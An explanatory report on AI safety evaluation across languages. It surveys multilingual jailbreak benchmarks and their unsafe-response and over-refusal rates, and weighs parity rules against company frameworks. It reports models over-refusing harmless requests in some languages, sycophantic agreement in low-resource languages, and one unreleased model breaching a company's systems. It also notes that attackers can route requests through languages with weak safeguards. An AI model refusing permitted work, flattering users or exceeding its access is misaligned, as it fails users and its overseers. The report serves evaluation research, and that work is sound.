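# Should AI safety evaluations be required to show equal performance across languages?

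## Safety evaluations, languages and the idea of parity

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do serious damage, helps people who ask it for harmful things, or fails people who depend on it for ordinary things. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text. Developers run many of the tests before a release and publish some of the results in a document called a system card or model card. Government institutes and university researchers also run their own tests.

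People speak more than 7,000 languages, and chatbots will try to answer in many of them, but most safety work happens in English. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, reviewed major recent international safety efforts, including the commitments that 16 AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and found that none addressed safety across languages explicitly or prominently. One possible response is to require language parity, meaning that results on a stated safety measure differ between languages by no more than a stated margin. What parity would involve depends heavily on the measure.

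### Three kinds of evaluation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains all three kinds, so it is a convenient guide. Both names refer to one model, which is offered to the general public as Fable, with extra safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with looser ones. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists much the same chapters for the November successor, Fable 5.2.

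Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could help a malicious user do if it had no safeguards. Anthropic judged that this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Such judgments matter because many leading developers have written frameworks that, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them, work by if-then rules: if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the developer must add certain protections or withhold the model.

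Parity is not a goal in this kind of test, because a model that is worse at weapons design in Hausa than in English does Hausa speakers no injustice. Language still matters because testers want to find the most a model can do. Performance is generally highest in English, so an English test probably comes close to that maximum, though it cannot rule out stronger performance in another language.

A safeguard is training or filtering meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, and testers check it by sending requests the model should refuse. Anthropic does this across 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Some safeguard tests use a single plain request. In others, a simulated user steers a long conversation towards something harmful, or the tester tries a "jailbreak", a way of asking designed to get around the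 safeguards.

A good result on one safeguard test is weak evidence of how a model will do on others. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, give the example of an international exercise, conducted partly in Swahili, that tested AI agents (models that act through software tools) for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They consider it serious work, but it did not cover hate speech, self-harm or any of the other content harms in their audit, so it should not be taken as a test of Swahili safety in general.

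Reliability tests concern users with no bad intentions. Anthropic ran its model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 patient conversations with expert-written marking criteria, and on Global MMLU, a multilingual exam of general knowledge. These tests matter for safety as well as quality, because a confident wrong answer to a question in Bengali about a child's fever is dangerous, and safeguards against misuse will not catch it. The card's language coverage is also uneven, with 42 languages in the knowledge exam but only seven in the main safeguard tests.

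### One test item, from request to grade

MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful requests, each available in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used it to test 61 model configurations, which are models with particular settings.

Suppose the request is for help with a theft. The testers send the Swahili version to the model ten times, because a model's answers vary by chance and a single answer could mislead. An automated judge, here the language model GPT-5.2, then scores each answer from 5 for a safe refusal down to 1 for an unsafe response, with 0 for anything invalid or missing. Zhang and colleagues count scores of 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe, and they exclude the zeros.

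Suppose that eight of the ten Swahili answers score 4 or 5 and two score 2. If each answer counts once, the item adds two unsafe answers out of ten. The model's unsafe-response rate in Swahili is the share of its answers to all 315 harmful test requests that are unsafe. Many papers call this the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. Some developers publish the share of harmless answers instead. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for Fable 5.1, which makes the unsafe-response rate 5.33%.

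*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test that compares such rates between languages. One openly available model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%) when the same requests were translated into five other languages. Machines did all the translating and grading, and some of the detailed results rest on very few answers. The highest rate, 24% for one group of requests in Yoruba, comes from six answers graded unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker has checked.

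To check the automated judge, Zhang and colleagues had two people grade 300 of the answers by hand. The people agreed with the judge on safe or unsafe in 93% to 97% of cases. That is reassuring, although native speakers graded only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, and the graders used Google Translate for the other foreign languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers a joint testing exercise in several languages that was stricter, because the person's grade stood wherever a person and the automated judge disagreed.

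A model may give a "safe" answer only because it did not understand the question, and this problem is worse in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues checked for it in xAI's Grok, the one family of models where they suspected it, and found it in just 2.2% of cases. The problem looks larger in *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, where graders use a separate category, "deflection", for off-target or incoherent answers. Without such a category, a judge that looks only for refusals will count gibberish as harmful help, while a judge that looks only for harmful content will count it as safe.

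The same item can be turned into a harmless request, such as a shopkeeper's question about how to prevent theft. A model that refuses this request is over-refusing, and its over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. Readers need both rates, because a model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero but be useless. According to the review of earlier benchmarks in *PowerBench* (2026), models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones too.

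Both rates depend on the requests, the grading and the version of the product as well as on the model, so a figure of, say, 5% means little without those details. Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless requests through the API, the bare connection that software companies use, and its unsafe-response rate there was 5.33%. On Anthropic's own chat site, where the model also gets standing instructions about safety, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and its unsafe-response rate was 0.47%. The models in *TukaBench* often refused close to half of the harmless requests, possibly because they reacted to alarming words and missed the sense of the sentence. Anthropic also grades strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged the user but still contained procedural detail.

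### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has plenty of digital text for training and testing, while a low-resource language has little, however many people speak it. Onuoha and colleagues note that a language is commonly classed as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) follows a grouping used by many researchers, which classes English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese as high-resource, Arabic, Korean and Thai as medium-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource.

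Bengali has several times as many speakers as Italian, yet Italian is the high-resource language of the two. Bengali is not an exception. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages that together have over 1.2 billion speakers but are still underrepresented in training data.

The amount of data in a language does not match its number of speakers because what ends up online depends on who had computers and internet connections early, which institutions paid for digitisation, and which languages schools and governments used. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while languages from poorer countries have a small share even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Peppin and colleagues add that war, political repression and a lack of research funding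 also keep some languages out of the data sets. When civil war broke out in Myanmar, 35 volunteers who had been collecting Burmese text for one of the researchers' projects had to stop.

Studies also apply these labels differently. Several count Swahili as low-resource because it falls below the 0.1% line. Onuoha and colleagues class it as a middle case because researchers have built more test sets for it than for Hausa, another of Africa's largest languages. A rule that used the term "low-resource languages" without defining it would leave Swahili's status open.

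English dominates safety training partly because it dominates the earlier stages of training. A model first learns from web text, where English is the largest part. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using data sets that are almost entirely in English, and refine it with ratings of its answers, which mostly cover English and a few other major languages. Safeguards come from this same process, and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) says developers largely assume that what a model learns about harm in English will carry over to other languages. To fill the gaps, developers often translate English safety data by machine. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that two filters for harmful content, one for 17 languages and one for 119, rely substantially on such translations. But machine translation also tends to be worse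 for languages with less text to learn from, a pattern that the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds in two major translation systems. The shortage of text therefore affects both the translated safety data and the tests that should show whether that data made the model safer.

### What a rule could require, and what "equal" could mean

Lawmakers have several options, which they can combine. A parity mandate requires a model to show language parity before or after release. A minimum floor is a binding absolute standard that a model must meet in every covered language, whatever its result in English. A covered language is one to which the rule's testing or reporting duty applies. A duty to test requires the developer to run stated safety tests in each covered language, and disclosure by language is a duty to publish or report the results for each language. Neither of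 these two duties requires a particular result.

In a hypothetical example, a parity mandate allows unsafe-response rates to differ by at most two percentage points between languages, and a minimum floor allows a rate of at most 5% in each language. A model with a rate of 1% in English and 4% in Bengali would meet the floor but break the parity mandate, while a model with 8% in both languages would meet the mandate but break the floor. Both models could go on sale if the law imposed only a duty to test or disclosure by language.

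People may not agree on what should be equal, although the discussion so far assumes they do. Some people mean equal accuracy, so that a question gets as good an answer in Amharic as in English. Equal accuracy could mean doing as well on the same exam in translation, or on the much harder test of questions that Amharic speakers actually ask. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

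Others mean equal protection from harm, which raises the question of who is being protected. Peppin and colleagues distinguish between users who encounter harmful answers by accident because the safeguards in their language are weak, and malicious people who choose a language because its safeguards are weak. In the first case, the victims are mostly speakers of that language. In the second, they could be anyone, including people who speak only English, since the attacker needs just one language with weak safeguards and a translation tool. Safeguards can also fail by being too strict, as when a filter blocks harmless speech in a language it processes poorly.

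Equal access is a separate question of whether people can use the model on similar terms. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed far more tokens to express the same content in many non-Latin scripts. Users of those scripts therefore pay more and wait longer, even if every answer is accurate and safe.

These three kinds of equality can conflict. A developer could bring the unsafe-response rate in Yoruba down to the English level by making the model refuse nearly everything in Yoruba, or by blocking the language altogether. Yoruba speakers would then have equal protection on a measure of harmful answers alone, but would get little or no use from the model.

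## What tests show about safety and accuracy across languages

The first multilingual safety tests, in 2023, suggested that a model's safeguards are weaker in languages with less text online. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced one of these tests, XSafety. The researchers took 200 items from each of several existing tests, dropped sentences tied to Chinese culture (most of the material came from a Chinese data set), and had professional translators translate the items into nine other languages, for a total of ten. Models did much worse on XSafety in other languages than in English, and early work with MultiJail found the weakest safeguards in low-resource languages.

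Larger studies from 2026 still find gaps between languages nearly everywhere, but the rule no longer holds reliably. The worst-performing language varies by model and test, and for some models it is English.

### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers from their 61 configurations in ten languages. The configurations cover 16 models from five developers, with most models run at four levels of randomness. Most of the models are small and cheap, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

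In 22 of the 61 configurations, the unsafe-response rate was higher in English than in any of the other nine languages.

| Model family | Unsafe-response rate, safest to least safe configuration | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2% to 6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2.3% to 4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5% to 11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3% to 28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% to 3.0% | 4 of 4 |

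The gap was largest in Grok, where the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of this gap came from the versions that answer without reasoning first (35.4% versus 18.8%). The gap was only about three points in the reasoning versions. GPT models were more in line with the older research and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The figure of 22 counts four settings of one model separately, though they are not independent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one setting for each model, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English. DeepSeek's rates are all around 3%, so its reversal may be tiny in practice. English was also the least safe language when the researchers pooled every configuration. But Grok makes up more than a quarter of the pool and has by far the highest rates, so a different choice of models could easily give a different worst language.

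Zhang and colleagues then repeated the exercise with part of XSafety and again found 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53. They take this as confirmation that the reversal is not specific to MultiJail. The confirmation is only partial, because eight Grok configurations dropped out of the reversed group and eight GPT configurations replaced them. Some models do seem to be less safe in English, but which ones depends on the requests.

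Nobody has explained the reversal yet. Requests originally written in English may work better in English, but Zhang and colleagues doubt this explanation, partly because they understand XSafety to be machine-translated, unlike MultiJail. However, the 2023 XSafety paper describes using professional translators, so the two tests differ less than this argument requires.

### Separating the model from the language

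A raw gap between English and Swahili could come from the model, from the language, or from a handful of odd requests. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrow a method from exam scoring called item response theory. In an exam, a student's chance of getting a question right depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Here the student is a model, and a safe response counts as a right answer:

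P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ (theta) is the model's general safety.
- δ (delta) is how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes requests in general, for all models.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language, after everything else.
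- α (alpha) is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

If a model has the study's average θ of 0.92, a request has the average α of 2.72, and β is 0 (a value made up for this example), then the sum in English is 2.72 × 0.92 = 2.50. This gives a 92% chance of a safe response.

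Now suppose the same request is in Swahili. In this example, δ is −0.26, the average across models and languages other than English; γ is 0.10, which is also made up; and τ is 0.46, the median size of these request-specific gaps. The model's side of the equation is 0.92 − 0.26 = 0.66, and the difficulty side is 0 + 0.10 + 0.46 = 0.56. Multiplying the difference of 0.10 by 2.72 gives 0.27, which corresponds to a 57% chance of a safe response.

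If τ were zero, the figure would be 82%, so about 10 points of the 35-point fall come from the model and the language, and 25 come from this one request. A developer who saw only the total might retrain the model for Swahili generally, when it would be better to find out what is wrong with the request.

Bad translations explain some of the gaps between languages. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme cases, including slang that lost its criminal meaning, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall. The largest gaps were more common for concrete harms such as theft and weapons than for discrimination, and more common in Javanese and Swahili than in other languages. Even in Javanese, only 44% of the requests were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in seven of the other languages.

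The method can only tell a difficult language from difficult requests if some requests behave the same way in every language, so Zhang and colleagues pick 40 that seem to and use them as anchors. In tests on simulated data, where they knew the right answer, this worked well when some requests got harder in translation and others got easier. A regulator would worry most about the case where requests only get harder. When half of all requests got harder and none got easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were wrong, which is worse than picking at random.

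For a language it has not seen, the predictive model correctly ranks a random pair of one safe and one unsafe answer 87.5% of the time, while simple averages for each language do no better than chance. For a family of models it has not seen, it does slightly worse than a plain table of past rates for each request and language.

Results also depend on which model grades the answers. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the automated judge raised GPT-4o-mini's unsafe-response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. The choice of judge can also affect comparisons between languages, because the two judges disagreed on 16% of answers in Javanese but 7% in Italian. In low-resource languages, models were more likely to answer the same request safely one time and unsafely the next. Testing each request only once would therefore be least reliable in these languages, which are the ones people are most concerned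 about.

### Twelve translations of the same request

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri looked at consistency within one region. Their IndicSafe test has 500 prompts written in English about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics in South Asia, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. A quarter of the prompts are harmless. Ten models answered all 6,000 versions, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

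A model's responses to all 12 translations of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. Exact agreement among 12 responses is a very demanding standard. If each response independently had an 85% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only 14% of the time. The labels also make the inconsistency look more harmful than it is, since a polite refusal in Tamil and a harmless explanation in Hindi count as disagreement. GPT-4o, which assigned the labels, makes mistakes, and one mistake can make 12 matching responses count as disagreement. Its agreement with human graders was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

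Other figures in the study are more useful. In 63.3% of cases where a prompt was labelled harmful in English, most of its translations were labelled harmful too. A looser consistency score for each model ranged from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3. These inconsistencies are real, and someone who switches between Hindi and Odia could run into them, but they occur far less often than nine times out of ten.

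Safety depended far more on the model than on the language. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.6%, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o mini and 49.5% for Qwen 1.5. Of the ten models, Qwen's share of safe answers varied least across languages, but it had little room to vary because under 5% of its answers were safe overall. Under a rule that measured only differences between languages, the worst model in the study would rate as the fairest.

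Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also measured over-refusal. Models usually refused between 4% and 9% of the harmless prompts, but Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and more ambiguous answers than Hindi and Marathi. Part of this difference may come from the limit of 200 tokens per answer. Some scripts need more tokens per word, so answers in them must be shorter, and some of the "ambiguous" ones may just be unfinished.

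### Attacks written for each country

IndicSafe and MultiJail were both translated from English, so they miss harms that exist in only one country. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired ten countries with one language each and built 450 attack prompts for each pair around local institutions and crimes. The Korean set, for example, includes fraud involving *jeonse*, the large lump-sum deposit that many Korean tenants pay. Language models drafted the material, and two native speakers per country chose what to keep.

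A separate set of 100 everyday requests per country tests cultural sensitivity. Each contains a detail a local would notice, such as a plan to thank someone with chrysanthemums in France, where they stand for death. The model passes if it points out the problem without being asked.

These are the averages for ten leading models, with their accuracy on a sample of Global MMLU, the general knowledge exam:

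| Country and language | Unsafe-response rate | Cultural problems noticed | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 34.5% | 69.5% | 89.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 38.7% | 52.9% | 85.3% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 39.1% | 38.5% | 84.5% |
| India, Hindi | 42.2% | 37.7% | 84.9% |
| France, French | 43.6% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
| Germany, German | 43.9% | 51.6% | 86.2% |
| Japan, Japanese | 47.9% | 51.5% | 85.8% |
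| Spain, Spanish | 48.3% | 47.2% | 87.7% |
| South Korea, Korean | 52.8% | 59.8% | 84.4% |
| UAE, Arabic | 57.0% | 44.1% | 84.7% |

English does best on every measure, but the other languages in the table do not rank by how much text is available in them. Spanish, for example, has a higher unsafe-response rate than Indonesian, Turkish or Hindi. General ability in the language does not explain the pattern either. Across all pairs of model and language, higher exam accuracy went with fewer unsafe answers (a correlation of −0.47, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but the correlation shrank to −0.03, practically zero, once Choi and colleagues removed each model's average and each language's average.

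The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2.8% of the attacks and Mistral Large 3 to 98.8%. The most consistent result in the study was that seven of the ten models did worst in Arabic. One of them was Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate of unsafe answers was 4.0% in English and 21.1% in Arabic, so a model with a low average can still have a wide gap between languages. Grok 4.20 had a rate of 3.1% in English and 48.2% in Spanish, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for earlier versions of Grok. Both the versions and the tests differ, so there is no way to tell which caused the change.

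These rates are much higher than any ordinary user would see, because Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on another model. A more serious problem for comparing languages is that each country has its own attacks. The Arabic ones may just be stronger, and the design cannot separate the effect of language from that of country.

For cultural sensitivity, the researchers could partly separate the effect of language from the effect of country by asking about seven of the countries in both English and the local language. On average, models detected 47.5% of the problems either way. They did slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. Models seem to have learned less about some countries, whatever language they are used in. A parity rule that compared only languages could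 miss this, since a Turkish user who switched to English would get much the same poor result.

Lack of knowledge is only part of the problem. The models recognised 83.2% of the same sensitivities when researchers asked about them directly, but 49.9% when they appeared as details in a larger request.

### Agreeing with the user

The old pattern is clearest in a test without any attacks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six open models across 38 languages and 33 topics, from technology to illegal activities. With 150 items for each topic and language, the total was 1.13 million tests.

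The models did not write anything. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses, and calculated which of them the model finds more probable. The score of a reply is the average log-probability of its tokens:

S = (1/N) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token N)]

Each probability is conditioned on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens, N, keeps long replies from scoring lower just because they are long. If the agreeing reply scores −1.2 and the other scores −1.5, the item counts as sycophantic.

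Shah and colleagues sorted the languages into 19 with plenty of data, 14 with less, and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions. All six models were more sycophantic in those five languages than in the 19 with plenty of data. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 (24.1% to 35.2%) to 36 points for Sarvam-M (20.5% to 56.8%).

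Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, had a rate of 19.5% in the middle group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. That was slightly below its rate in the best-supported languages. Gemma 3 showed almost no increase in the middle group. Models evidently don't have to do worse in low-resource languages, at least when a developer has worked on those languages specifically.

The gap was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral topics. Safety training evidently gave users of the least-supported languages no extra protection on dangerous topics.

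The evidence for a bias toward agreement is less clear in Khmer. A model choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, and the averages in the least-supported group of languages are between 35% and 57%. Mistral 7B's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% could reflect a bias toward agreement in those languages or poorer understanding of the replies. Several models did agree more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain by guessing.

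All six models are fairly small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Shah and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because the probabilities their method needs are not available for those models, so the results do not show how GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 would behave in Lao. Small open models still matter because people with poor internet connections can run them on their own devices.

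### Refusal or failure to understand

Any good result in a low-resource language, including the finding that some models are safer in Bengali than in English, would be weaker evidence of safety if the models gave "safe" answers only because they failed to understand the prompts.

Choi and colleagues found strong evidence of the problem in 27 local models, built mainly for one country or a small group of languages. They counted irrelevant or incoherent answers separately from real refusals. Models with fewer unsafe answers tended to have more incoherent ones, with a correlation of −0.81. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because each answer can go in only one category, so a model with 90% unsafe answers has at most 10% left for anything else.

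A model can have a low unsafe-response rate because many of its answers are incoherent or irrelevant. The French model CroissantLLM gave unsafe answers only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant and only 29.1% were proper refusals. The Indian model Param2 properly refused just 3.1% of the time. Of the seven local models with unsafe-response rates below 35%, four gave more incoherent or irrelevant answers than proper refusals. By contrast, Sarvam-105B gave unsafe answers 34.7% of the time, and nearly all its other answers were proper refusals.

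Zhang and colleagues found a far lower figure in Grok, 2.2% of answers across three low-resource languages. The figure was highest in Javanese, at about 4%, and removing those answers raised the Javanese unsafe-response rate only from 15.4% to 16.1%. Grok was still clearly less safe in English, where the rate was 22.3% after the same correction.

The two results are compatible because the models are very different. Many of the local models are small, and CroissantLLM scored close to chance on the knowledge exam. The ten leading models that Choi and colleagues tested almost never gave irrelevant or incoherent answers, which fits the result for Grok. The definitions of failure also differ. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if the model had evidently not understood the language, and treated any engagement with the content as genuine, so they would miss cases where a model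 understood the topic but not the request.

Misunderstanding often explains why small models' results look safe, but it probably doesn't for large commercial models in fairly well-supported languages. Neither study covers languages such as Hausa or Amharic, where the *TukaBench* results suggest the problem may be larger.

### Accuracy by language

Gaps in accuracy between languages used to be very large. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results on tests translated into five African languages. On one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 26.1% in Hausa and 6.1% in Amharic. The newer GPT-4o mini scored 42.7% in Amharic, which was much higher but still less than half its English score.

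Leading models now have much smaller gaps between better-supported languages. In the ten languages that Choi and colleagues tested, average accuracy ranged from 89.2% in English to 84.4% in Korean. But the models got 10.8% of the questions wrong in English and 15.6% in Korean, so a Korean speaker would still run into about 44% more errors than an English speaker.

Anthropic's current models do well on average. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU (an exam in Indian languages) and 90.5% on INCLUDE (which covers 44 languages), according to figures from the June 2026 system card that a reader copied to the forum Hacker News. But a model can have a high average and still do much worse in one language. If 41 languages scored 93.8% and one scored 70%, the average would still be 93.2%.

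Scores for each language are more informative, and Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives them for Fable 5.2 and three other current models. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score, which makes comparison with English easy but can make a weak model look better than a stronger one. A model that scores 60% in English and 57% in Swahili gets 95%, while one that scores 95% in English and 88% in Swahili gets about 93%, although the second is much more useful to a Swahili speaker. Anthropic also advises customers to test the languages that matter to them.

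New models do not always improve in every language. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on an exam it had professional translators translate into 13 languages. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* found that GPT-5's standard version did slightly worse than the older o3 in all 13. The version that reasons before answering did slightly better than o3 in Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi and several other languages, but slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

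A good exam score also does not guarantee good answers to everyday questions. The models that averaged 84.5% on the exam in Turkish detected only 38.5% of the cultural problems in ordinary Turkish requests. Developers publish more exams than tests of everyday requests, perhaps because exams are easier to translate and mark.

### What happens to real users

These studies measure how models respond to test prompts, not how often people come to harm. Harm also depends on how often people ask such things, whether they believe the answers, and what they do next. A language with a high unsafe-response rate but few harmful requests could have less harm than English. There could also be more harm in a language with a low unsafe-response rate, especially where people have few doctors or lawyers to ask instead.

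The tests do include health, law and elections. IndicSafe has prompts about health misinformation, and XL-SafetyBench covers dangerous advice and political misinformation, where the ten leading models gave unsafe answers 40.7% and 43.8% of the time on average. But those were deliberate attacks. The results show that someone can get a model to write election falsehoods in Korean, but not whether a Korean voter with an honest question would get a false answer. The sycophancy test is closer to ordinary use, since a person with a mistaken belief might well ask a chatbot to confirm it, but the models in that test only chose between prepared replies.

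There is much less direct evidence from deployed systems. The World Bank makes the plausible claim that models are often too inaccurate to be useful in places where information is hard to get, but it does not measure their accuracy there or how errors affect people. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who use the same product in different languages, or have doctors and lawyers review samples of real conversations. Developers hold most of those conversations, so outside researchers would need their help.

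*One Model, Many Personalities*, by a product manager who works on multilingual AI and writes as hilaryan, summarises Anthropic's July 2026 findings on how Claude's behaviour varies by language: Claude is briefest and most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English and most open about its own limitations in Dutch. These differences could matter to someone asking about a medicine or a contract, even if every answer passed a safety test. A shorter answer might leave out a warning, though it might also be easier to follow. Anthropic's researchers suggest that uneven training data may be the cause, and write that they "aren't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable".

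## What frontier developers' frameworks and national AI laws require

Developers are best placed to look for gaps between languages, since they have the models, the testing budgets and users' conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but those rules do not require safety tests in any particular language. OpenAI's plan for complying with California's law on the most capable models has no language requirement either. Both companies have signed a voluntary international pledge on multilingual evaluation.

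### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from highly capable models.

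In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and under the EU's code of practice. The older framework remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

| Framework | Purpose | Harm it covers | Languages testers must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Company policy | Catastrophes, such as threats to human existence | None named |
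| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Company policy | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None named |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Legal compliance | Severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | None named |

Most problems researchers have found in other languages are far below these thresholds. A model that agrees with a mistaken Khmer speaker, or misses a cultural problem in Turkish, will not cause 50 deaths in one incident. Small errors could add up to serious harm in a language with tens of millions of speakers, but the harm would be spread over many incidents. Both companies address less severe harms outside these frameworks, for example in Anthropic's usage policy.

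The frameworks cover weapons and cyberattacks, where an attacker can choose which language to use. OpenAI commits to identifying the plausible ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and to finding safeguards for each. Researchers have known since 2023 that safeguards can be weaker in some languages. An assessment that ignored this weakness would seem to fall short of OpenAI's standard, even though the standard does not mention languages.

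For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably get around the safeguards. English tests alone would not support that case very well either. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

OpenAI also promises to choose a measure for each safeguard and a threshold the safeguard must meet. This is the closest either company comes to a duty to reach a result, but OpenAI makes both choices itself and can combine results from different languages.

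Suppose a filter has to catch 95% of dangerous requests, and the test set has 900 in English and 100 in Hindi. If the filter catches 98% of the English requests and 70% of the Hindi ones, it catches 952 out of 1,000, or 95.2%. It passes, although it misses 30 of the 100 Hindi requests.

Language may matter even more for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion. People who want to influence Korean voters will probably write in Korean, and Choi and colleagues found that leading models often gave unsafe answers to attacks involving political misinformation. OpenAI includes manipulation among the risks in its governance framework but is still working out how to assess it. The company thinks monitoring a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. That could be right for large campaigns, which leave patterns that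 a single test would miss. But the protection then depends on how well the monitoring works in Korean, and the framework sets no standard for that.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with test results and a discussion of how well its safeguards work. Anthropic does not promise to break the results down by language. In some cases an outside reviewer must judge whether the report contains enough information, and a reviewer could well object if the evidence covered only English. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge the outcomes.

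Companies can also rewrite these rules whenever they like. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It needs its board's approval for each change and must publish the new version, but it doesn't need a regulator's permission. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* shows that OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1 to classify its Astra model. A company could therefore add a promise to test in 20 languages and remove it in the next revision.

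### What companies test anyway

Developers already do more than their frameworks require. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's main safeguards in seven languages, though its scaling policy did not require testing beyond English. The seven do not include low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Anthropic could add them next time or go back to testing only in English without breaking its policy.

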